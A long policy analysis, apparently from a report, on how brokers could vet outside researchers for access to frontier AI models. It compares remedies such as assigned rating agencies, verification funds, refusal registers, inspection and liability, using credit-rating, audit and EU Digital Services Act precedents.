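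A developer's own interests should make it demand strong protection against theft. Suppose a control costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 1%. If a breach would cost the developer $500 million in stolen secrets, the control saves it $45 million a year on average. Now suppose the breach would instead let somebody misuse the model and cause $100 million of harm, $10 million of it to the developer. The control would then save the developer only $0.9 million a year on average, less than the $2 million it costs, even though it would reduce total harm by $9 million.

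A developer may have more to lose than this example suggests, since a serious incident could bring lawsuits or another government ban. But it will still spend too little on protection if it expects others to bear much of the harm. A broker that wanted the developer's business could therefore protect the weights very well while doing too little to prevent misuse.

Researchers have more reason to prefer lax security, because they bear much of the cost of meeting the rules. *Model access for third-parties* considers whether outside groups should improve their security in advance, for instance by obtaining a certificate or hiring consultants. Senior employees at AI companies thought this was the best way for outsiders to keep their access. The paper supports the idea less strongly, because it would probably be expensive when no company had said which standard it would accept. A small university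 group might well choose a broker that didn't ask for a certificate.

A broker could relax only the controls it was responsible for. Hurel and colleagues leave the technical controls, such as secure environments and accounts that expire automatically, to the developer. They make the broker and developer jointly responsible for most of the other measures, including security training and staff screening. If researchers worked with the model on the developer's own computers, a lax broker could not simply hand them the weights. It could still approve a careless team or fail to tell the developer that somebody had left a project.

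In 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without technical controls, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on a public file-sharing network. Vetting could not undo the leak once anyone could copy the files. Developers of closed models now rarely take this risk, so the case is more useful for deciding how they should give access than how many brokers there should be.

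### More routes and laxer routes

Competing brokers could make a breach more likely by adding routes to a model or by making one of those routes less secure. If each route has a 1% chance of a breach each year, five independent routes have a 4.9% chance of at least one breach (1 − 0.99⁵). If one broker then relaxes its controls and the chance of a breach through its route rises to 10%, the overall chance rises to 13.5%.

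| Routes to the model | Yearly chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|
| One strict route | 1.0% |
| Five strict routes | 4.9% |
| Four strict routes and one lax route | 13.5% |

The extra routes add 3.9 percentage points to the total risk, and one broker's lax standards add another 8.6. If the four strict brokers each halved their own risk, the total would fall only from 13.5% to 11.8%. Bringing the lax broker back to 1% would cut it to 4.9%.

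Whether adding brokers raises the risk of a breach depends on where that risk comes from. If each broker keeps its own systems and passwords, every new broker gives attackers another target. But if the risk comes mainly from the researchers, splitting the same group among five brokers need not be more dangerous than using one. Each broker would have a fifth of the researchers and a 0.2% chance of a breach, so the total would still be about 1%.

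In that case, the danger is that researchers move to the lax broker. If its loose requirements make its researchers ten times as risky as the others, the total chance of a breach is about 2.8% when it has a fifth of all researchers, and about 5.5% if its easy terms attract half of them. Competition can therefore make access less secure even if the other brokers keep their standards.

Access can be offered through more routes without adding vetting bodies. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) covers the company's own products, linked cloud accounts and third-party platforms, but users apply to Anthropic. The additional routes create more places where security can fail, but they don't give a rejected applicant another reviewer to try.

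Two risks in the RUSI framework matter for every kind of access. Somebody may steal a researcher's login details, or an account may stay open after the project has ended. Hurel and colleagues found that both make other threats worse. A broker could neglect to guard against them with little consequence to itself, since a researcher is unlikely to complain about keeping an account for too long and a developer might not know that the project was over. Lavinda found no stated duration of access in six of the ten academic programmes.

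### When the developer is the client

A broker that depends on developers may instead be tempted to keep security strict but favour researchers who are unlikely to criticise those developers, or accept limits on what researchers may publish. Its careful paperwork would then make it look demanding even though its standards for independence had fallen.

This could distort what the public learns even if every study is honest. Suppose half of the qualified applicants plan to look for serious flaws in a model, and half of their projects find one. The other applicants study less sensitive questions, and 10% of their projects find a serious flaw. If a broker chose equally from both groups, 30% of its projects would report serious flaws. If it gave 90% of its places to the second group, only 14% would, and the published research would make the same model look safer.

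A developer can have this influence without paying the broker. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its work inside the company, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests during the pilot. The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to screen visitors for security and conflicts of interest, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a refusal on those grounds was justified.

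The agreement has some protections against abuse. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the uncut report. This is much more open than was usual a few years ago. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside organisations published between 2023 and 2025. Seventeen scored zero on disclosing how the company had chosen and paid the evaluators, so their readers could not have noticed if a developer had favoured friendly evaluators.

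Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to refuse poor terms. Before the pilot, Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work might achieve little if evaluators lacked the access they needed. It later said that OpenAI's terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, but it went ahead with the pilot. In December its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had narrowed the assignment to "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

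Apollo may have been right to accept, because limited access can still reveal useful information. It had also secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, and it clearly felt free to criticise OpenAI. But an organisation with less standing might keep quiet for fear of losing its place. If several brokers were competing for the same access, one that held out for better terms could lose to a rival that accepted the first offer.

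This pressure may work even when a developer makes no threat. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, a commenter from METR wrote that the organisation is not very adversarial towards AI companies in its everyday work and has some options it doesn't use. Another commenter thought METR had a good reason not to reveal any special access, because other groups would then pester the companies for the same treatment. That commenter wanted to keep the burden and risk to companies as low as possible while outside access depended on their goodwill. Others objected that safety groups should not hold back on the companies' behalf. These remarks are informal, but they show how people can start to protect a developer's interests for the sake of future access.

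SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, provides a counterexample. OpenAI gave it early versions of GPT-6.2 Astra in October. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how one version, with some of its protections switched off, rarely refused a set of harmful requests. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused them all. An evaluator can therefore depend on a developer for access and still publicly report a serious problem. But this was a fairly easy case for OpenAI, because versions with full protections had refused the requests throughout and the company had fixed the weakness before release. A finding that delayed a release or cast doubt on a model already in use would be a harder test.

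A broker that served several developers would depend less on any one of them. But Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies might accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. A developer would therefore have a sound security reason to demand that a broker work only for it, and AI companies have already discussed this restriction with evaluators.

Competition among brokers would further strengthen the developer's position. A developer with only one broker has to accept its researchers or refuse them openly. If there are five brokers, the developer can give more access to the one whose researchers cause it the least trouble, without refusing anybody or giving a reason. The other brokers would then have less access to offer, however carefully they vetted their applicants.

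## Changing who chooses and pays the certifier

A developer can reward a lenient broker only if it influences which broker gets the work or the money. Some reforms would have a third party choose the certifier. Others would change who pays the certifier, or when, so that its income no longer depends on its verdict.

### A board to assign rating agencies

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken on the ratings of structured finance products, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 146*. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* reproduces its text. Under the amendment, an arranger seeking a first rating would have to apply to a new Credit Rating Agency Board instead of asking an agency directly. Investors would hold most of the board's seats. The board would pick an agency it considered qualified to rate that kind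 of product. It could use a lottery or a rotation and could send more work to agencies with better records, but it could not consider the arranger's preference. The arranger would still pay the fee, which had to be reasonable.

The amendment would have stopped both shopping and catering for the first rating. The arranger could not have collected several opinions and published the best, and an agency could not have won the job by promising a good grade. But arrangers could still have bought more ratings afterwards.

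Suppose three honest agencies make independent errors, typically of one notch. The board assigns one of them. The arranger then asks the other two for ratings and publishes the higher one if it beats the assigned rating. On average, the highest published rating is 0.85 notch too high, the same as if the arranger had chosen freely among all three. An investor who averages the published ratings will be 0.42 notch too high. Only an investor who ignores the extra rating will be right on average. The amendment would at least have helped that investor by requiring arrangers to make clear which rating came from the assigned agency.

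### What Congress passed instead

Christopher Dodd, the Democrat in charge of the wider financial bill, had objected that the idea needed more study, according to a news report quoted by Daily Kos. The final Dodd-Frank Act left out the board, and its section 939F instead gave the SEC two years to study whether assignment was feasible, how to measure the accuracy of ratings, and how else to pay agencies. The SEC was then to set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", using Franken's version unless it found a better alternative. The section set no deadline for setting up the system.

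The SEC's staff received 32 comment letters, six of them from rating agencies, according to JD Supra. *Credit Rating Agencies* (2012), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that letters opposing every alternative payment model slightly outnumbered those supporting Franken's. The report identified seven alternative models, none in use. Some of their inventors saw little point in developing them further because regulators seemed uninterested.

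In the study, published in December 2012, SEC staff doubted that assignment would do much about conflicts of interest, since arrangers could keep shopping for supplementary ratings and some agencies might not apply to take part. They compared assignment with two alternatives, changing the rule that gives rival agencies access to an arranger's data and paying agencies differently. According to the law firm Orrick, they recommended a roundtable as the next step. The SEC held its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* in May 2013, with one panel on each option, but never introduced assignment. Rutkowski's *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete*, a letter to the SEC, passed on a Brookings Institution recommendation to introduce assignment for structured products.

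The wording of section 939F probably mattered as much as the objections, because a regulator that doubted the remedy and faced a divided response could keep studying the remedy indefinitely without clearly breaking the law.

### Objections to assignment

An agency that receives a steady share of the work has less reason to do it well. To address this, Franken proposed that the board evaluate each agency every year and adjust its share. But it takes a long time to learn whether ratings were right. Suppose 2% of a careful agency's bonds default within three years, compared with 4% of a careless agency's. By the two-standard-error test used earlier for vehicle inspectors, the board would need about 200 bonds to tell the agencies apart, and would have to wait three years after the last rating. It would actually need more bonds than that, because bonds backed by similar loans tend to default together.

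The board would also be a new target for anyone who wanted to influence ratings. Opponents warned the SEC that the board might give in to political pressure and distort the market for asset-backed securities. Franken said his amendment put investors in charge, "not the government" (ThinkAdvisor, 2010). But putting investors in charge would not guarantee strict ratings, because life insurers are investors too, and a high rating lowers the capital they must hold.

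SIFMA, a trade group for securities firms, including some that arrange these deals, argued in *The SEC’s Credit Ratings Roundtable* (2013) that every model for choosing and paying rating agencies has conflicts and distortions that must be managed. That is true, but some conflicts do more harm than others. A board member who favours one agency is a smaller problem than a market in which every agency has to please the arranger to get work.

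Assigning certifiers at random makes it harder to match work to expertise. In 2011, eight agencies were registered to rate asset-backed securities, and the three largest had issued about 94% of the outstanding ratings of structured products. An equal lottery would have given 62.5% of new work to the other five, which had little experience of it. The amendment avoided this by letting the board consider each agency's capacity. But the more the board relied on experience, the more work would have returned to the three agencies whose ratings had failed, and the easier it would have been for an arranger to guess which agency it would get.

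Randazzo, then director of economic research at the Reason Foundation, called assignment by a board a "highly engineered solution" and feared unintended consequences. He proposed letting outside firms challenge ratings and build a reputation by winning those challenges. Challengers could expose agencies that lower their standards to win clients, and no board would be needed. But they would need the same data as the agency, and somebody would have to judge who was right.

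### Paying before the verdict

A smaller reform is to change when the fee is paid. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with S&P, Moody's and Fitch on structured products, reportedly for three years. Arrangers had to pay for an agency's initial analysis before it began, instead of paying only if they liked the result.

Bolton and colleagues find that up-front fees eliminate catering in their model, because the agency is paid before it reports. But issuers can still shop for ratings by paying three agencies and agreeing with two of them not to publish. In the running example, where a notch saves the company $100,000 a year, the best of three ratings is worth about $85,000 a year more than a single rating if errors are typically one notch. If each agency charges $50,000 in advance, the company recovers the cost of the two extra ratings in about 14 months,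 and the bond runs for ten years. Bolton and colleagues would therefore combine up-front fees with automatic publication of every rating.

Outside the model, agencies could still have reason to cater to arrangers. Cuomo's agreement did not rule out further payments after the initial analysis, and an arranger with another deal next month could hire whichever agency had been generous this month. The SEC limits an agency's dependence on any one client by forbidding it to rate a client that provides 10% or more of its revenue. In March 2026 the SEC refused to exempt the agency Egan-Jones from the rule after a client had asked for an unusually large number of ratings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026). A similar limit would not work for access brokers that developers paid directly, because a broker would need at least eleven clients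 of equal size, and there are not that many large frontier developers.

An agency paid up front may also stop trying. In the model, if the agency could decide how carefully to study a product after receiving the fee, it would learn nothing, and issuers who foresaw this would not hire it. This is less of a risk with the statistical models that agencies build before any client pays. Bolton and colleagues conclude that up-front fees need to be combined with supervision of agencies' methods.

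They also consider making every issuer buy a rating from every agency. No agency could then lose a client by being strict, and investors would see all the opinions. But agencies that everybody has to hire could raise their prices. For access brokers, the rule would also need a way to settle disagreements. If an applicant needed approval from all five brokers, and each wrongly refused 10% of fit applicants independently of the others, 41% of fit applicants would be turned away.

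### When investors pay

A few small agencies still sell ratings to investors, as all the agencies once did. An issuer cannot suppress a rating it dislikes or threaten to stop paying the agency, but it does not have to help the agency either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010), these agencies work mainly from public financial data and statistical models, without confidential information or regular interviews with the issuer. This method works better for a large public company than for a pool of loans that only the arranger has examined.

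Investors also have their own interests. The SEC asked whether subscribers might pressure an agency if they are allowed to hold only highly rated products or have bet that prices will fall. A few large subscribers could supply much of a small agency's income. Opposing pressures might cancel out, but outsiders would struggle to notice bias in ratings that only subscribers see.

The research mentioned earlier found investor-paid ratings more conservative than issuer-paid ones, which fits the theory that agencies are more lenient when issuers pay them. It does not establish that the lower ratings were more accurate, especially as the investor-paid agencies had less information. The investor-paid model has also not attracted enough business to spread. According to Jim Hamilton's blog (2011), seven of the ten agencies registered in 2011 depended mainly on issuers, and two of the other three had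 begun to seek more business from issuers, especially for asset-backed securities.

For brokered access, the relying parties include anyone a misused model might harm. They can't buy subscriptions, so public funding would be the equivalent of investor-pays.

### A fund between developer and verifier

Kalkar and colleagues propose making AI companies pay for verification through a compulsory fund. One body would designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) for particular kinds of work and check how well they do it. A separately governed fund administrator would collect fees on a sliding scale, assign an IVO to each evaluation and pay that IVO. Neither companies nor IVOs would help run the fund.

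IVOs would bid for an assignment by submitting a plan to the administrator. The administrator would first rule out those without the necessary expertise or security, then compare costs among the rest. If several qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. A company could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a relevant qualification, but it could not pick a replacement. IVOs would be paid as they completed agreed stages of the work, whatever they concluded. They would get no bonus for finding more failures, since that would bias them toward reporting failures.

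The scheme would stop shopping, because the company would not choose its verifier. It would also remove the main motive for catering, since a satisfied company could not choose the same verifier again. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid IVOs to sell advice to the companies they evaluate, because an IVO could otherwise be lenient in the hope of a consulting contract.

Separating designation from payment is also useful because a body that had to find a verifier for every job might hesitate to expel one it needed. Kalkar and colleagues weaken this separation by placing the administrator inside the designation body for efficiency, although they would give it independent governance and yearly audits.

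The precedents cited for the plan support parts of it. US public companies must pay fees to the board that oversees auditors, which can take legal action against those that don't, but they still choose their own auditors. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a firm to pay for an outside review, and may appoint the reviewer itself. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that hears appeals against its content decisions, but the board still depends on Meta for further funding. A voluntary fund for frontier AI would also depend on continued contributions, and the loss of one large developer could leave it badly short of money. The closest test of the whole combination is the Gujarat experiment, in which random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements cut false passes by 80%.

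### A levy and a lottery for access brokers

A similar fund could pay access brokers. For example, if four hypothetical developers had annual revenues of $40 billion, $30 billion, $8 billion and $2 billion, a law charging each of them 0.015% of revenue would collect $6 million, $4.5 million, $1.2 million and $0.3 million, or $12 million in total. The levy is based on revenue because a charge for each researcher admitted would reward developers for turning researchers away.

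Five brokers share 3,000 applications a year. The administrator classifies each application, so that a team can't reach different brokers by describing a hacking project as something milder. It then draws one broker at random from those qualified in the field and without a conflict of interest. That might leave two brokers for a biology project and four for a study of a model's internal workings. An applicant who withdraws and reapplies goes back to the same broker.

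The broker receives $2,000 for each completed review, whether it approves or refuses the researcher. Unlike a fee for each researcher placed, this flat fee gives the broker no reason to approve more people, but it does not make the broker careful. If a thorough check costs $1,500 and a quick one costs $300, the broker keeps $1,200 more by doing the quick one.

The administrator therefore has someone repeat a random fifth of the checks. If a repeat always reveals a skipped step, the penalty must exceed $6,000 ($1,200 divided by 0.2) to make skipping unprofitable. As with pollution audits, rechecking works better for facts that a second person can confirm than for scientific judgement.

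Monitoring approved projects needs staff who are separate from the brokers. If brokers earned a fee for each project they monitored, they would again gain by approving more. If they monitored their own projects for a fixed sum, each approval would add work without adding pay, so they would gain by refusing.

### After a refusal

A refused researcher could correct the application, object to a biased broker or appeal. The rules for appeals matter because a fresh decision by a second broker gives the researcher another try. The table assumes that each reviewer independently misjudges 10% of applicants, whether fit or unfit, and that refused applicants use every remaining chance.

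| Rule | Fit applicants approved | Unfit applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| One broker decides, no appeal | 90% | 10% |
| A second broker can overturn a refusal | 99% | 19% |
| Two more brokers must both vote to overturn it | 98% | 11% |
| Applicants may try all five brokers | Over 99.9% | 41% |

Requiring two votes to overturn a refusal keeps most of the benefit of a second opinion and adds little risk, but it costs more. If 5% of applicants are unfit, as in the earlier example, 3,000 applications would require about 690 extra reviews, costing $1.4 million. After paying for these, $6 million of first reviews and $1.2 million of repeat checks, $3.4 million would remain for monitoring and administration.

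The researcher might also go straight to a developer that still ran its own access programme. Franken's amendment left the same gap by allowing supplementary ratings, and developers could use it to favour friendly researchers. Banning direct access would block useful collaborations. A milder rule would require researchers to state in their publications whether they got access through the lottery or from the developer.

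A dissatisfied developer could report a careless broker, challenge an assignment because of a conflict of interest, or veto a researcher for a specific security reason, but it could not cut the broker's fee or send the next application to a rival. Under Franken's amendment, an agency that turned down an assignment had to explain why in writing, and the explanation would appear in an annual report. A similar rule for vetoes could show whether a developer kept vetoing its critics, although the published explanations would have to omit sensitive details.

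Developers could still apply pressure informally, by being slow to set up accounts for unwelcome researchers, lobbying for a smaller levy or offering jobs to brokers' staff. To guard against the last problem on its own board, the amendment required members to disclose any job talks with agencies, issuers or investors and to withdraw from decisions about those parties.

### The cost in speed and choice

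Assigning applicants to brokers adds a step and gives brokers less reason to decide quickly. Suppose three brokers qualified for a project take 10, 20 and 60 days to decide. Applicants who could choose would go to the fastest until it had a queue. If the administrator instead picks among the three at random with equal odds, the average wait is 30 days, plus the time the administrator needs, and the slowest broker loses no business. The administrator could set a deadline and pass late cases, along with the fee, to another broker. It should not treat a missed deadline as approval, because a broker could then approve applicants by doing nothing.

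Researchers could no longer pick a broker that knew their subject especially well, and a strict broker could no longer attract strong applicants the way S&P attracted strong insurers. The administrator could give more work to brokers whose checks proved reliable, but it would judge them mainly on the parts of vetting that somebody can repeat.

These drawbacks are easier to justify for access to a model without safeguards than for free credits on a public product, where choosing among brokers and getting a quick answer probably matter more.

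## Common minimum rules, shared refusals and a single gatekeeper

Random assignment takes away the applicant's choice of broker. Other remedies keep that choice but limit how brokers can compete. A broker could still attract applicants by working quickly or knowing their field well, for instance, but not by skipping identity checks or ignoring another broker's refusal.

### Minimum rules and inspection

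A regulator could set minimum rules for all brokers. It might require them to confirm an applicant's job directly with the university, have two specialists read each proposal, and close accounts when a project ends. Inspectors would check a sample of files, and a broker that kept breaking the rules would lose its licence. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar system for AI auditors, in which a non-profit "auditor of auditors" could revoke accreditation and the government would give final approval to its standards. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends publishing disciplinary outcomes and keeping public registers of the people and firms that assess AI systems.

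The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors in the US, is the model for the auditor of auditors. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and publishes a report on each inspection. The firms it inspects still compete for clients, so its record shows what inspection can achieve without changing who chooses and pays the certifier.

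DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied auditors' opinions on internal controls, the procedures that protect a company's accounts from error and fraud. An auditor that finds a serious weakness must issue an adverse opinion. Audit firms issued more of these after a critical inspection. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% after a mild report (the 10th percentile of deficiency rates) and 5.2% after a harsh one (the 90th). Auditors were more likely to issue adverse opinions to companies whose accounts really did contain material errors, so they had not simply become more negative.

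Some foreign governments bar the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors, even if the auditors' clients are listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to report serious weaknesses and to warn that a client might not survive. The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began, which makes it more likely that inspection caused the improvement. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* concludes that most of the evidence favours inspection, though it has strong critics.

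Unfavourable reports on auditors seem to hurt their careers more than their firms' business. DeFond and Lennox cite research in which such reports reduced auditors' pay and chances of promotion but did not significantly reduce US audit firms' market share. Publishing reports on access brokers might likewise do little to drive applicants away from a lax broker, and might even attract them to it. The regulator would then have to penalise the broker, or developers would have to stop accepting its approvals.

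### What inspectors cannot check

PCAOB inspectors mostly examine whether an auditor did the work. In DeFond and Lennox's sample, inspectors found inadequate testing of internal controls in 17% of inspected audits, but faulted the auditor's assessment of a known weakness in only 2%. They never criticised an auditor for failing to issue an adverse opinion.

An inspector of access brokers would face the same limit. The inspector could tell from the file whether a broker had called the university, but not whether the broker was right to trust the team with a model that has no safeguards. Brokers could follow every rule and still compete for clients by approving doubtful projects.

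A regulator would learn more from disguised test applications than from overall approval rates. Suppose a careful broker wrongly approves 10% of unfit applicants and a lax one approves 20%, while both approve 90% of fit applicants. If 5% of applicants are unfit, the careful broker approves 86.0% of all applicants and the lax one 86.5%. By the two-standard-error test used earlier, the regulator would need about 19,000 ordinary applications to detect the difference, but only 36 test applications it knew to be unfit.

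But a convincing fake researcher is harder to arrange than a car with a known fault, because a real university would have to cooperate. The application would also need a flaw that any competent reviewer should catch, such as a forged reference, so the tests would reveal little about how brokers judge borderline projects. The regulator could still detect bias against critics by submitting pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant had criticised the developer, and comparing the results.

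### When the overseer becomes lenient

Like an assignment board, an overseer is a target for anyone who wants laxer standards. Recent events at the PCAOB show how hard it can be to tell whether an overseer has weakened.

In 2025 PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits they reviewed at the four largest firms, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023, as Ho and Flook (2026) reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The rate at Ernst & Young fell from 28% to 5% in one year. The firm credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

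George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts that audits improved so quickly. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), Kramer points out that the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings in private, so the board may have removed some before publication, though Kramer acknowledges that this is speculation. The four firms' rate had been as low as 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), so 8% is less unusual than it looks from the recent fall alone. Inspectors also choose most audits by risk, and a change in how they choose could change the rate.

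There are clearer signs that the PCAOB has softened its approach. It completed 28 enforcement actions over audits in 2025 before its chair left in July, but only five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board has proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. These changes may reflect a reasonable view that the old rules cost too much, but they show that a common minimum can fall for every certifier at once.

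### A register of refusals

Minimum rules do not prevent shopping. Five careful brokers still give an unfit applicant five chances, and none of them knows about the others' refusals. A shared register would fix this. Brokers would record each application when it arrived, add the outcome later, and check the register before approving anyone. They would have to record withdrawals too, or applicants could keep a likely refusal off the register by withdrawing first.

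A single refusal is useful but weak evidence that an applicant is unfit. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 applicants are unfit and brokers misjudge 10% of each group. The first broker refuses 45 unfit applicants and 95 fit ones, so a refused applicant has a 32% chance of being unfit. A register that barred people after one refusal would exclude about twice as many fit researchers as unfit ones. If a second broker independently refuses the same person, the chance that they are unfit rises to 81%, and after a third independent refusal it exceeds 97%.

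The main danger is that brokers copy each other's mistakes. If five brokers each independently refuse 10% of fit applicants, all five would refuse only one fit applicant in 100,000. But if brokers refuse 90% of the fit applicants they know another broker has refused, all five would refuse almost 7%. To prevent this, a broker could record its own provisional decision before it looks at earlier ones. If it wanted to approve somebody another broker had refused, a third broker would also have to agree. The register makes this two-vote rule, described earlier, enforceable even if applicants choose their brokers.

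The register could also harm privacy by exposing unpublished research ideas and unproven suspicions about named people. Brokers could limit this harm by recording only the applicant's identity, the type of project, the outcome and a short reason, and by deleting old entries. Applicants should be able to see and correct their entries.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, report that an Irish regulator refused their team's request for social media data, partly because they had not proved their status as researchers. They worked full time at universities, but had submitted the proof in a language the regulator did not officially use. A register of refusals that recorded only "researcher status not proved" would be accurate but would still make them look like impostors.

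A register could also help a developer blacklist its critics. If the developer vetoed one critical project and the register recorded this as an ordinary refusal, the veto would count against the researcher at every other broker. Brokers should record vetoes separately, with the developer's name, and not treat them as evidence that an applicant is unfit. Refused researchers also need a way to appeal to a panel independent of both the broker and the developer. If an appeal succeeds, the panel should correct the register as well as the decision, because other brokers would otherwise still see the mistaken refusal.

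### One final decision

Another way to stop shopping is to let several bodies receive applications but only one decide them. The EU's Digital Services Act does this for researchers who want data from very large platforms under Article 40(4). Each EU country has an authority called a Digital Services Coordinator, and researchers may apply to the one in their own country or the one where the platform is established. The European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains that the coordinator in the researchers' country forwards the application with an initial assessment, but the coordinator where the platform is established always decides.

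A Dutch researcher who wants data from TikTok therefore gains little by looking for a friendlier authority than the Dutch one, because the Irish authority, Coimisiún na Meán, will make the decision anyway. The platform may still have some choice of regulator, since it can consider regulators when it decides which country to put its European headquarters in.

On 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied through the Dutch authority for TikTok data about paid political content and the 2024 Romanian presidential election. The Irish authority refused on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, because the application failed five of seven criteria, including those on data security and commercial independence. The researchers learned that the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion and that Irish law governed the whole procedure.

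Goanta and Iamnitchi blame much of this on their own preparation and support strict safeguards for such sensitive data. But two members of their team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so researchers without that experience may find the procedure even harder. The authorities had also published little guidance when the team applied.

Demand has been lower than expected. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what’s next* reports that in a survey by the Irish authority, 103 researchers planned to submit 602 applications in the first year. At that rate, authorities would have received about 335 by 19 May 2026. They had received 49, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), and the Commission was still working with platforms to start the first data requests. People often submit fewer applications than they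 plan to, so the gap does not prove that the procedure deters researchers.

Giving one authority the final decision can also create a bottleneck. The Irish authority was responsible for 15 of the 25 platforms and search engines that the Act covered in 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher survey report* (2025). Even after approval, the platform can ask for changes to the data request, enter mediation or appeal, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide.

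But leaving the decision to platforms can produce uneven results. X rejected about three quarters of researchers' applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters, according to media researcher Axel Bruns's blog, Snurblog. The applicants may have differed, but a single authority could at least apply the same standard to applications for both platforms.

This system will soon apply to ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). The Act has no separate category for large AI services (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). It gives researchers access to data for studying risks to society, but nobody has yet tested whether that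 access could extend to fine-tuning a model.

One body could make the final decision on access to each developer's models, while several brokers helped researchers prepare their applications. The brokers would compete to submit successful applications. A good broker would have caught the language mistake in the Dutch team's documents. But brokers might also coach weak applicants to give the right answers, so the deciding body would still need to check the facts itself.

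### Making brokers pay for harm

Liability would let brokers set their own standards but make them pay when careless approvals cause harm. In the earlier examples, a quick check saved a broker $1,200 per applicant, but one in 200 researchers approved by a lax broker misused a model each year, instead of one in 1,000. If each case of misuse causes $1 million of harm, lax vetting adds $4,000 of expected harm per researcher each year. A broker that had to pay for that harm would choose the thorough check.

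The case for applying liability to AI developers is similar. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on California's plans for frontier AI, argues that liability rises automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which often know the cheapest ones. The compulsory insurance Weil proposes, described earlier, would add an insurer's judgement of the risk.

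An insurer may have more reason to invest in safety than its customers do. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses around it. The owner ignores that benefit, but an insurer covering the whole street gains from it. An insurer covering all the access brokers would have reason to pay for a register of refusals, even if no single broker did.

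A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making frontier AI companies share liability for one another's catastrophic failures, so each has a reason to watch the others. The companies might form a mutual, an insurer owned by its members. Brokers could do the same. If five brokers shared every loss equally, each would pay a fifth of the cost of a lax rival's mistakes and would want that rival to improve or leave. But each would pay only a fifth of the cost of its own mistakes, which would weaken its reason to be careful. The mutual would therefore need to inspect its members or charge lax ones more.

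Liability is much less effective for very large harms. Suppose an extra check costs $1,500 per researcher and cuts the chance of a $1 billion disaster from ten in a million to one in a million. The check prevents $9,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But a broker with $5 million to lose reduces its expected loss by only $45. Even if the law required $50 million of insurance, the check would reduce the combined expected loss of the broker and insurer by only $450. They would need about $167 million at stake for the check to pay for itself.

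Victims would also struggle to trace the harm to a broker, and the developer may not want to release its records. A broker that must pay for harm from projects it approves, but not for research lost when it refuses, has reason to refuse useful projects.

Insurance may not be available soon either. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether promised safeguards exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still lacked a way to verify customers' precautions. Without one, an insurer can raise everyone's premium but cannot reward careful brokers. Partnership on AI would therefore require AI assessors to carry professional insurance only once the market is mature enough to offer it.

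### A single gatekeeper

If there is only one broker, a refused applicant cannot try another. The broker would still need to record its refusals, since an applicant could resubmit the same project and hope for a different reviewer. A single broker also cannot lose applicants to a more lenient competitor, but economists disagree about whether monopoly makes a certifier more useful.

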